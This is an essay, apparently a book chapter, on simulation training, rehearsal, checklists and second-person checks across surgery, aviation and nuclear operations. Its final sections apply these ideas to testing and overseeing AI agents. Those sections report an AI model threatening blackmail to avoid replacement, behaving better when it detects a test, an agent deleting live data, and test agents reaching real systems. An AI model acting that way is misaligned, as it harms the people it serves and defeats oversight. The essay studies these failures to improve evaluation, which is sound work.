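People who know which steps of a job allow no retry can practise those steps beforehand, where mistakes do little harm. Weick listed simulation among his substitutes for trial and error, and the four professions use it for skill training and for rehearsal. Skill training teaches a kind of work, such as flying a particular type of airliner, and the same course serves everyone who does that work. Rehearsal prepares a team for one upcoming operation, such as tomorrow's repair of an artery in a patient whose scans the surgeon has already seen. Researchers have run far more trials of skill training than of rehearsal, and many of the best come from keyhole surgery.

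### Training a surgeon's hands

In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons at Yale to their normal training, or to normal training plus a simulator. The simulator showed simple shapes rather than organs. The trainee held two real instrument handles, placed a virtual sphere inside a virtual cube with one and touched the sphere with the other, which stood for the electric hook surgeons use to separate tissue. Four experienced surgeons had done the exercise to set a target score. Trainees had to reach that score twice in a row, equally well with both hands, which took them between three and eight sessions of about an hour.

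Each of the 16 then performed part of a gallbladder operation on a patient, assisted by a senior surgeon. Two reviewers watched the videos and counted errors. Neither the surgeon nor the reviewers knew which training each person had received. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the other group 7.38. The senior surgeon had to take over the instruments six times, always from someone in the group without the simulator.

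That is a large difference for so little practice, but the study defined "error" broadly. Nearly a third of the gap came from minutes in which the trainee made no progress. The reviewers also counted each kind of error at most once a minute, so a slower operation could collect more errors. The simulator group was 29% faster, although with 16 people that difference could have been due to chance.

The more serious limit is that the scoring covered only the separation of the gallbladder from the liver. It began after the trainee and the senior surgeon had completed the critical step of identifying and cutting the cystic duct and its artery. Way and his colleagues traced nearly all the bile duct injuries they studied to misperception. A simulator made of spheres and cubes trains technique, but it cannot teach surgeons to question whether they have found the right duct.

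Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues tested a simulator closer to the real job in *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery* (2009). Trainee gynaecologists in Denmark used it to practise the whole operation of removing a fallopian tube until they matched experts twice in a row, which took a median of 28 simulated operations and just over seven hours. In their first real operation of this kind, they scored a median of 33 on a scale from 10 to 50, against 23 for trainees without the simulator, and finished in 12 minutes instead of 24. In earlier work, surgeons who had done 20 to 50 such operations also scored about 33.

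Larsen and colleagues analysed 21 of the 24 trainees. One of the three they excluded had not completed the simulator course, and excluding such people tends to make a course look slightly better than it is. They say they did not design the trial to measure complications. A senior colleague supervises every novice, so patients should do equally well in either group, and a trial large enough to detect a difference would need more trainees than exist.

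Pooling the trials does not solve this problem. *Virtual reality training for supplementing standard training in surgical trainees*, a 2013 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered eight trials with 109 trainees in total. Simulator training cut operating time by about 12 minutes compared with no extra training. Cochrane rated all eight trials at high risk of bias, and none reported deaths or complications.

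Nine years later, *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 trials on gallbladder surgery, some with patients and some with pig organs. Trainees who had used a simulator were about eight minutes faster than those with no extra training and did better on one standard rating scale. On another scale, designed for keyhole surgery, the difference was small enough to be chance. This is odd because the two scales usually agree closely. The simulators showed no advantage over simpler practice boxes fitted with a camera. In one Norwegian trial, the group without any simulator training did better than the group trained on a sophisticated simulator that imitated the resistance of tissue.

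The trials suggest that beginners who practise on a simulator until they meet a set standard operate faster and more neatly the first time. It is unknown whether fewer patients come to harm, and most of these trials provide little evidence about the moments when a surgeon has to recognise something.

### What an hour in the simulator is worth

Aviation researchers have long measured how much simulator practice carries over to the aircraft. In the early 1970s the psychologist Stanley Roscoe popularised the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the amount of real flying that each simulator hour replaces:

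$$\text{TER}=\frac{Y_0-Y_X}{X}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the number of flight hours a pilot needs to reach some standard without a simulator, and $Y_X$ is the number needed after $X$ hours in the simulator. If a pilot needs 10 flight hours without the simulator and 6 after 8 simulator hours, the ratio is $(10-6)/8=0.5$. Each simulator hour replaced half an hour of flying, so the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than half as much as a flight hour.

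The ratio usually falls as practice continues, because people learn the easy parts first. Suppose four more simulator hours reduce the flying time needed from 6 hours to 5.5. The ratio for those four hours is only 0.125, and the ratio for all twelve drops to 0.375. The ratio can also be negative, when practice teaches something that the pilot then has to unlearn.

The same calculation works with operations instead of hours. If Larsen's rating scale is a fair guide, 28 simulated operations brought trainees to the level of people who had done 20 to 50 real ones, so each simulated operation replaced 0.7 to 1.8 real ones. This estimate is generous because it rests on one score from one operation per trainee.

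For irreversible work, the ratio leaves out the main benefit, which is that a student can mishandle a failure in the simulator, perhaps several times, and find out why. An instructor cannot let a student mishandle an engine failure on a real take-off run, so simulator practice for it replaces almost no real hours.

Regulators have built their rules around that benefit. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades full flight simulators from A to D. The highest grade requires a cockpit that moves in every direction, a wide view of the outside world, realistic sound, and behaviour that matches recordings from test flights of the actual aircraft. An experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new aircraft type entirely in such a simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may carry paying passengers, with a training captain in the other seat. Airline pilots return to the simulator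 typically every six months, and can lose their licence to fly the type if they perform badly.

In the 1970s many American reactor crews trained on a few shared simulators that copied another plant's control room. After Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules, and since the late 1980s it has generally tested operators on a simulator that models their own plant's control room and works with its procedures. Operators follow a retraining programme of up to two years and take an operating test every year.

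Nobody has run a randomised trial of simulator training for airline pilots, and nobody could sensibly withhold it from half of them. The case for it rests on the surgical trials, on studies of how well student pilots' simulator training transfers to the aircraft, and on the low accident rate of modern airlines, which has many other causes.

### Rehearsing one operation

Surgeons repair a bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery, by passing a folded tube of fabric and metal up through the arteries of the groin and opening it inside the bulge. They steer by X-ray. They cannot easily move the tube once they have fully released it, and if it sits a few millimetres too high it may block the arteries to the kidneys. Every patient's arteries are different, so general skill helps only partly.

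Desender, Van Herzeele and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-specific Rehearsal Before EVAR*, tested whether practising on a model of the individual patient would help. They recruited 100 patients at six hospitals in Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain, and built a virtual copy of each patient's arteries from a scan. For a randomly chosen half, the surgeon, assistant and scrub nurse rehearsed on the copy less than 24 hours before the real operation.

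The teams that had rehearsed made 0.08 major errors per operation, or roughly 4 in 50 operations, while the others made 0.34, or roughly 17 in 50. An error counted as major if it delayed the operation by more than 15 minutes, harmed the patient or would usually have had the potential to cause harm. The rehearsed teams also made fewer minor errors, 3.14 per operation against 4.24. The numbers are small, and the true reduction in major errors could plausibly be anything from 30% to 92%. Rehearsal made no clear difference to the length of the operation or the dose of radiation. There were too few deaths to compare.

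Desender (2017) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Patient-specific virtual reality simulation*, that errors also fell by 70% in the parts of the operation that the teams had not rehearsed, which complicates the result. She attributes this to the rehearsal working as a team briefing, in which three people agreed on the sequence, the equipment and the likely hazards. That is plausible, and it fits her finding that experienced teams, who had least to learn about technique, showed the larger drop in major errors.

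But observer bias could also explain the result. Desender recorded the errors herself during each operation, and she knew which teams had rehearsed. Two assessors who did not know this accepted 95% of her list, but they could only strike out events, not add ones she had missed. If she watched the unrehearsed teams a little more closely, the rehearsed teams would appear to make fewer errors in every part of the operation, including parts they had not practised. The trial cannot separate these explanations. It also had no group that received only a good briefing, which would have been much cheaper than using the simulator.

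Later work has not settled the size of the effect. *Influence of patient-specific rehearsal on operative metrics and technical success* (2020) compared 30 rehearsed repairs with 30 unrehearsed ones and found a median time of 44 minutes with rehearsal and 55 without. Desender's larger trial had not found this saving. *Simulation-Based Virtual-Reality Patient-Specific Rehearsal Prior to Endovascular Procedures*, a systematic review, concluded that rehearsal improves skills, but rated the evidence as low and did not estimate the size of the improvement.

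A famous rehearsal in spaceflight was useful because the team failed it. In the last weeks before Apollo 11 flew in July 1969, flight controllers in Houston repeatedly practised the Moon landing while a separate group of engineers introduced faults into the simulation. In one of the final runs, the engineers triggered a program alarm, a numbered code that the lander's computer displayed when its software had a problem. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, had no rule for that code. He called for an abort, and the flight director, Gene Kranz, ordered one.

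At the debriefing, the simulation supervisor told them the abort had been a mistake. The code meant the computer had more work than it could finish. In that case it was designed to drop the less important jobs and keep steering, and nothing else in the simulation had suggested danger. Kranz told Bales's group to work out the right response to every program alarm, and Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported Bales, handwrote the answers on a sheet.

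On 20 July, when the lander was a few minutes from the surface, the real computer raised similar alarms. Garman recognised them and told Bales that the landing could continue as long as the alarms did not come too often. Bales called "go", and did so again when more alarms followed.

The simulation did not predict the fault in the real descent, when a mismatch between electrical signals made a radar that the crew did not need for landing take up the computer's time. Nobody had built that mismatch into the simulator. But the rehearsal had revealed a gap in the controllers' knowledge, and once they had filled it, the cause of the alarm hardly mattered. This account comes mainly from the people involved, and nobody can know what Bales would have done without the list. In the one comparable case, however, he did not have it and called an abort.

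### When practice teaches the wrong thing

Regulators test all pilots on the same emergencies in much the same form so that they can compare them fairly. As a result, pilots arrive knowing roughly what will happen. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment on how this affects them. They put 18 airline pilots through three emergencies from regular training: a stall (in which the wings lose their lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in its familiar form and when they did not expect it.

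When the emergencies took their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and almost identically. Their responses were worse and varied widely between pilots when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Casner and colleagues concluded that the drills had taught pilots how to respond but had given them little practice in recognising when to. Way's surgeons had also failed at recognition. In a later simulator experiment, pilots who had trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected one, which suggests a partial remedy.

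People can also learn something false in a simulator. On 12 November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, flew through the spinning air behind a larger aircraft shortly after leaving New York. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard left and right several times. The resulting forces broke off the tail fin within seconds, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

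The National Transportation Safety Board traced part of the first officer's reaction to the airline's training. In one simulator exercise, the instructor announced turbulence behind a large aircraft, and the simulator then rolled the airliner almost onto its side. The software briefly disabled the pilot's controls to let the roll develop. Real turbulence of this kind does not roll an aircraft of that size so far. The Board concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the danger and a habit of reacting violently to it. A captain who had flown with him years earlier recalled him using the rudder aggressively in similar turbulence and saying that the course had taught him to.

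The Board named the pedal movements as the cause, and listed the training programme and the A300's unusually sensitive rudder controls as contributing factors. Airbus put more of the blame on the training, and American Airlines put more on the rudder controls. Either way, the exercise had a negative transfer effect that nobody noticed until the accident. Pilots passed it, instructors were satisfied with it, and no measurement taken inside the simulator could have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the simulator itself.

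At Three Mile Island, the simulator left something out. The operators had trained on a machine in Virginia that belonged to the company that built their reactor. In the accident the water level in one tank, the pressuriser, appeared to rise while the pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell, because coolant was escaping through the stuck valve at the top of that tank. According to the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, the simulator could not show those two things happening together. The crew had therefore never seen the pattern, and their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the tank. (The industry later rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms without first identifying the accident.)

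Flight simulators have had similar gaps. Until recently, their data mostly stopped near the start of a stall because test pilots had recorded little beyond it, so crews practised avoiding stalls but seldom practised recovering from full ones. The FAA has required American airlines to teach full stall recovery since 2019, but first had to set new standards for the simulators. In each of these cases, somebody had to learn about the dangerous state outside the simulator before anyone could train for it in one.

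### Practice for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have versions of both kinds of practice. For skill training, they build copies of the software an agent will use. Kang and colleagues, for example, tested POLAR in a simulated airline, shop and telephone company, where the bookings and refunds are entries in a made-up database that the tester can reset after each run.

Such copies take work to build, and many tools have none. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, uses a second language model in place of the tools. When the agent calls for, say, a bank transfer, the second model reads the description of the banking tool and writes a plausible reply. Testers can then try an agent on door locks or payment systems that nobody has copied. But the replies are invented, and when people checked the failures that ToolEmu had found, they judged that about 69% would also have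 been failures in the real world. The rest were unrealistic, like a simulated airliner rolling onto its side in ordinary turbulence, and training an agent on them might teach it the wrong lesson.

A dry run is closer to rehearsal. The real system shows what one particular action would do without doing it. Many databases let a user start a deletion, see how many records it would remove and then cancel, leaving the data unchanged. A user who expected to delete 12 records and sees 40,000 can tell that something is wrong in time to cancel. Tools that set up servers can similarly list what a planned change will create, alter and destroy.

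PocketOS lost its data because the agent lacked this kind of information. A preview showing which system used the volume and which backups were stored on it would have contradicted the agent's guess that the deletion affected only the test environment. Whoever reads a preview still has to compare it with what they expected, but if the agent wrote down its expectation beforehand, the software could make that comparison automatically.

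Dry runs also have limits. The data may change between the preview and the action. A preview covers only the system that produces it, so it will not show the emails that a second system sends when an order disappears. Some actions, such as sending a message, have no dry run because they cannot be partly done.

Where no preview exists, a model can try to predict the result. In WebDreamer, a 2024 system for agents that use websites, a language model describes the page that would probably follow each possible click, and the agent uses those descriptions to choose one. Its developers reported better results than with an agent that acted without looking ahead. This is attractive for irreversible actions, which an agent can't try and then undo. But a prediction uses only information the model already has, while a dry run gets new information from the system itself. At PocketOS, the agent's guess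 about the deletion was a prediction, and a second model working from the same files would quite likely have made the same one.

### What a clean record is worth

Agents have one great advantage over people as subjects for practice. A surgeon may need a career to do 3,000 operations of one kind, whereas a developer can start 3,000 copies of an agent and have the results within hours. A simple formula gives the value of a clean record of that length. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ runs with no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

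$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n simulator runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. The rule slightly overstates the limit when there are few runs. After ten runs without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%.

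Even 0.1% may be too high. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month could fail ten times and still be within that limit. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure.

A developer who knows which situation is dangerous can run fewer tests by testing only that situation. Suppose one real task in 1,000 includes a misleading label on a live database, and the developer runs 3,000 tests that all include one. If the agent gets every test right, it probably fails less than 0.1% of the time in that situation, so misleading labels probably cause failures in fewer than one in a million real tasks. Airlines similarly fill pilots' simulator sessions with engine failures, which most pilots never meet in service.

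All of this assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the conditions the agent will meet. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs are 100 runs each of 30 different tasks. They show that the agent is consistent on those 30 tasks, but they give the developer a sample of only 30 for tasks in general. By the rule of three, the agent could still go wrong every time on up to one in ten kinds of task. Running the same 30 tasks more times does not improve that figure. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, although the old runs remain some evidence if the change was small.

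### Agents that recognise the test

Casner's pilots did well partly because they knew what kind of session they were in, and there is growing evidence that language models can recognise signs of a test too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on records of agents using tools than on ordinary conversations. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

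A model that can tell a test from real use sometimes behaves differently in the two. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 managed email for an invented company. It learned from the messages that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that this was a test.

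The comparison was not randomised, so something else in the runs may have produced both the remark and the behaviour. What a model writes about its situation also may not reflect what drives its output. But even if recognising the test explains only part of the gap, that matters when counting clean runs. If an agent behaves well when it detects signs of a test, then 3,000 clean runs in a recognisable test put a limit only on its failure rate in such tests, and another 30,000 would only tighten that limit.

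Testers can weaken the cues that a scenario is a test by building cases from records of real work, since invented names, tidy files and suspiciously convenient temptations are easy to spot. They can also compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service, where the operator can log every call. A large difference in how often it asks for permission, for example, would suggest that the tests are not measuring what they should.

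### Tests that were not sealed off

Mistakes in a test are harmless only if their effects stay inside the test. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents undergoing security tests had reached the computer systems of real organisations. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had misconfigured the tests. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets, and some of what they did would have been correct against those targets.

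Older organisations have made the opposite mistake and taken an exercise for the real thing. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, which then showed a large incoming Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert after a few minutes. The agents in 2026 got out of their exercise into real systems, and may have had no reason to think those systems weren't part of it.

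PocketOS also belongs on the list, because its test environment stayed separate from the live system only as long as nobody used the token that the agent found.

This makes recognisable tests harder to fix. Developers make a test convincing by adding real file structures, working accounts, plausible addresses and perhaps an internet connection, and each of these is a possible way out for the agent. Flight simulators have no such conflict, because a more realistic cockpit still gives the pilot no control over a real aircraft. An agent's test environment has to be sealed by something the agent cannot change, such as accounts that exist only in the copy and a network that carries no traffic beyond it. A developer can test the seal before the first run by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment. If the attempt succeeds, the exercise is a real operation, and its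 irreversible calls need the same approval as any others.

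## Checking before the irreversible step

Practice makes errors rarer, but people still forget steps they have practised hundreds of times, and a skilled person can carry out a step perfectly on the wrong object. Surgeons, pilots, reactor crews and space mission teams therefore put a check between deciding on an irreversible step and taking it. The check is usually a written list, a second person or both. It helps more if people really look when they check, and if a second checker can see things the first one missed.

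### How a checklist works

On 30 October 1935 a crew took off from Wright Field in Ohio to show the US Army a new four-engined Boeing bomber, the Model 299. It climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed, and two of the men on board died. The aircraft had no mechanical fault, but the crew had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the tail's control surfaces still on the ground, so the pilot could not bring the nose down. The Army bought a rival bomber in quantity but kept a few Boeings for trials, and its pilots wrote short lists of what to do at each stage of a flight. In the usual account, they then flew those aircraft 1.8 million miles without a serious accident.

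The idea of a checklist was older than these, though retellings often call them the first. Lists that the US Air Service used in 1920 told pilots not to trust any altitude instrument, according to a line quoted in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA.

Crews use a checklist in one of two ways. With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads an item, and one of them carries it out and announces the new setting before they go on to the next. With a do-and-confirm list, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory, then go through a shorter list to confirm the important settings. Airlines mostly run do-and-confirm lists by challenge and response. One pilot reads out "flaps", for example, and the other looks at the flaps (panels that extend the wing for slow flight) and answers with the actual setting.

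Challenge and response gives the crew two chances to get each item right, because they first do it from memory and then two people check it against the list. A read-and-do list has no memory stage, so if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, no later step catches the omission. Read-and-do lists suit emergencies, which crews meet too rarely to remember every step.

### Why the list is short

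Degani and Wiener compared the checklists of two airlines that flew the Boeing 757. One airline had its pilots check 50 items between engine start and take-off, and the other had them check 13. The shorter list was close to Boeing's policy of including only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation and leaving out whatever the aircraft's computer already monitored.

A pilot on short routes may go through these lists up to ten times a day. Over six flights, a pilot makes 300 checks before take-off with the 50-item list and 78 with the 13-item list. Degani and Wiener warned that pilots with a long list may skip to what some of them call the "killer items", or rush through the whole list. A longer list can therefore lead to less checking of the items that matter most.

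Checklists tend to grow. After an incident, adding an item lets a manager show that the problem is settled, and lawyers prefer to include doubtful items. One airline's 757s twice landed with flight attendants still standing, although an automatic signal was supposed to prompt them to sit down. The government inspector had the pilots give the signal by hand instead, and added that step to the landing checklist, which pilots run during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

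The case for long checklists is that computers fail too. In 1987 and 1988, two American airliners crashed after taking off without their flaps extended, and the alarm for that mistake did not sound in either one. Degani and Wiener conclude that the industry will never agree on which items are important enough to include, and that a short list is hard to defend after an accident that a longer one might have prevented.

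### What crews do with the list

Degani and Wiener also watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one airline, without telling them the purpose. At night, some pilots took out the card but left the light off and recited the list from memory. Others touched the card without taking it out. Some of those reading the list never looked up to check their partner's answer, and the partner often gave the correct answer at once without looking at the setting. Some pairs called out several items and then answered them all together. A crew that does this completes the checklist and would sound almost normal on a voice recording, even though nobody has checked the aircraft.

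Crews can also fail to start a checklist. At Northwest Airlines, pilots usually finished the taxi checklist a minute or two after the aircraft began to move. On Flight 255, in Detroit in August 1987, new weather information and a check of runway data interrupted the crew. By the time they had finished, the aircraft was in a part of the airport without the sights that usually reminded them of the list. They took off without extending the flaps, and the crash killed 156 people.

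Key Dismukes and Ben Berman reported a similar study for NASA in 2010. They counted 899 deviations from procedure on 60 airline flights, about 15 per flight, and 194 of them involved checklists. Pilots still answered without looking, and some turned a do-and-confirm list into a read-and-do list by waiting to set each item until they reached it on the list. Dismukes and Berman mostly blamed the way memory and attention work, much more than carelessness. Pilots who have found the flaps correctly set on thousands of flights come to see what they expect and answer out of habit. Both studies observed ordinary flights, so they can't be used to measure how much these habits raise the risk of an accident.

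### Whether a checklist saves patients

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Thousands of hospitals took up the checklist, but the study had no control group, so other changes in those months could have contributed to the improvement. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) break the results down by country in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved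 by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. Only the hospitals in Jordan and the Philippines had a statistically significant fall in deaths, and five of the eight had no significant change in any outcome, although each hospital's sample was small. In the Philippines, wound infections fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%.

Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one between 2008 and 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

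This result is weaker evidence against the checklist than it may appear, because the data are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to 3% more. If the small drop was real, it amounted to about 64 lives in three months. But the data rule out the halving of deaths that Haynes's figures suggest. Day surgery, which made up 61% of the operations, does not explain the difference from Haynes's results. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths went from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be chance.

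De Jager and colleagues found the same inconsistency across 25 studies. Complications fell clearly in 10 of the 20 studies that counted them. Deaths fell clearly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. None of the studies from rich countries had a clear fall in deaths, compared with three-quarters of those from poorer ones. A checklist can only help where teams would otherwise skip a step, and hospitals short of staff and equipment may skip more. Three meta-analyses of the checklist all favoured it, but González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, rated confidence in each as "critically low", the bottom grade on a standard scale. The reasons included flaws in how they combined results and allowed for unpublished studies. Most of the studies they pooled were not randomised.

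A few randomised trials have tested the checklist. In an Indian trial with 700 patients having abdominal surgery, 10% died without the checklist and 5.7% with it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used a stepped wedge design at two Norwegian hospitals, in which five surgical departments adopted the list one after another, a few weeks apart, in random order. Researchers can compare each department with its own past and, because the departments switched at different times, partly separate the effect of the list from any general improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

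The 11.5% rate covers only the 2,263 operations in which teams used all three parts of the list. Including the 820 in which they skipped some or all of it gives a rate of about 12.4%, which is the fairer comparison because teams may skip the list when a patient is in trouble. The effect is still large, but the study randomised only five departments, which leaves a lot to chance. Orthopaedic operations also rose from a third of the total before adoption to more than half afterwards, though the effect held when Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this.

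It is less clear how the list produced such an effect. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, looked for the mechanism at one of the two hospitals. Where teams used the whole list, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the share with a warming blanket rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, which is more than these changes in care can explain. If early antibiotics nearly halve the odds of infection and blankets cut the odds by three-quarters, as the study's estimates imply, the extra antibiotics and blankets would lower infections only to about 6.5%. The rest must come from something nobody measured, such as better teamwork, or from differences between the patients.

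### Boxes ticked and items spoken

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 on. Urbach and colleagues suspected that this overstated actual use, and noted that the province had not required formal team training. But lack of preparation cannot be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme to introduce the list.

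Video recordings make the suspicion more plausible. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records. A nurse ticked off the hospital's 28 checklist items on a screen. Teams completed 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the videos. They paused before the first cut in every operation, but spent a median of about 40 seconds on the eight items. The final pause did not happen in 9 of the 45 operations, although the records showed it missing in only about 3.

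Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone spoke it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of an allergy in the notes did not count. The true amount of checking was probably higher than 47%. But staff had agreed to the recording and may have behaved better than usual. A hospital that reported only whether the team paused before the first cut would have scored 100% in this room, and Ontario's published figures were roughly of that kind.

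Researchers in Belgium found a similar gap in 212 operations on blood vessels. The more experienced the surgeon, the less likely the team was to complete the checklist. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on that study, Turley and Brindle (2026) relate the gap to habit, which turns a useful conversation into box-ticking for administrators. They recommend continuous video feedback and stronger leadership by surgeons. They may be right, but the Belgian study did not test whether either would save patients.

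The benefit was easier to see in a simulated operating room, where 17 teams from three hospitals managed a total of 106 crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team used a checklist for the emergency in a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% from memory, and every team did better with the checklists. The experiment did not measure survival, and the teams knew they were being studied.

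A surgical team may see a given crisis only once in years, so the crisis list gives them steps they have forgotten, while the routine list mostly repeats what they have just done. Degani and Wiener noticed the same contrast in cockpits, where pilots knew that skipping the emergency list could turn a malfunction into an accident but could come to see the everyday list as a nuisance. Much of the disagreement between the surgical studies fits this pattern. A list helps most when people need what is on it and use all of it, and helps little when a ministry just counts ticked boxes. This explanation is unproven, because teams that use the whole list probably differ from others in other ways too.

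### A second person

Reactor crews rely more on other people than on ticking off checklists. The second volume of the Department of Energy's handbook distinguishes several kinds of cross-check by when the second person looks. In a peer check, the worker touches the valve or switch and names the intended action while a colleague watches, and the two must agree before the worker acts. In concurrent verification, the second person works alongside the first and separately confirms each condition from the procedure and the label. In independent verification, the second person comes later, alone, and determines the valve's position without knowing what the first person found.

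Independent verification makes the second person least likely to copy the first one's mistake, but it happens after the action. It therefore works well for preparation, such as switching off the right circuit, where there is still time to correct a mistake, and is useless for a critical step, such as the electrician's cut through a cable. The crew has to check the cut beforehand, which means the two people have to stand side by side.

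Before acting on a spoken instruction, a crew member repeats it back and waits for the person who gave it to confirm that the repetition is correct. Pilots read back air traffic clearances in the same way. This catches misheard words, but not a wrong instruction that both people understand.

A check also has to require an explicit answer. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized, and more than 180 people died. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and, following the ship's practice, assumed they were closed unless somebody reported otherwise. The man who should have closed them was asleep, and nobody reported that they were open.

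### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss 1% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.01% of the time. They are rarely so unrelated. They may have had the same training, read the same badly printed label or trust each other. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a way to allow for this in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-1278. They defined five levels of dependence, meaning the degree to which a second checker tends to miss what the first one missed. If $N$ is the second checker's miss rate when working alone, the formulas give the chance of a miss once the first checker has already missed the error:

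| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | With $N$ = 1% | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 1% |

The formula for moderate dependence amounts to assuming that the second checker copies the first one's miss one time in seven and works independently the other six. For high dependence, the second checker copies the miss one time in two. Swain and Guttmann chose these shares by judgement, so the results are rough guides and not measurements.

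Under high dependence, a second checker only halves the errors that get through. Making that checker more skilful hardly helps. With a miss rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance that both miss stays at 0.5%, because nearly all of it comes from copying. A poor checker who is truly independent does better. One who misses 10% of errors brings the joint figure down to 0.1%, which beats an expert with even moderate dependence. (Swain and Guttmann in fact put the miss rate for a person checking routine work against written instructions at about 10%.)

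The bile duct injuries Way studied illustrate high dependence. The assistant in a keyhole operation usually watches the same camera picture as the surgeon, so an illusion that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. An X-ray of the ducts, taken after injecting dye, can show what the camera cannot. Surgeons still disagree about whether taking one routinely prevents injuries, because it helps only if someone reads it correctly.

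### Approval gates and the people behind them

The usual check on an AI agent is the approval gate. When a person reviews the requests, nearly everything that weakens a cockpit checklist can weaken the gate too. The requests look alike, almost all are fine, and answering takes one click.

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviews of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions have found that doctors override between about half and nearly all of the warnings.

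An agent's gate can easily create the same conditions. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule that held all 29 attack actions also held about 1,900 ordinary calls, so attacks would have made up 1.5% of what a reviewer saw. At Wolfe's 30% miss rate, the reviewer would have let about nine attacks through. This is only an illustration, because reading a request is not the same as searching a picture, but it is a reason not to count a held attack as a prevented one.

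Users also stop reviewing each request as they gain experience. Anthropic's researchers found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be sensible for code they can restore, but it does not work for a deletion that takes nine seconds, because they have too little time to step in.

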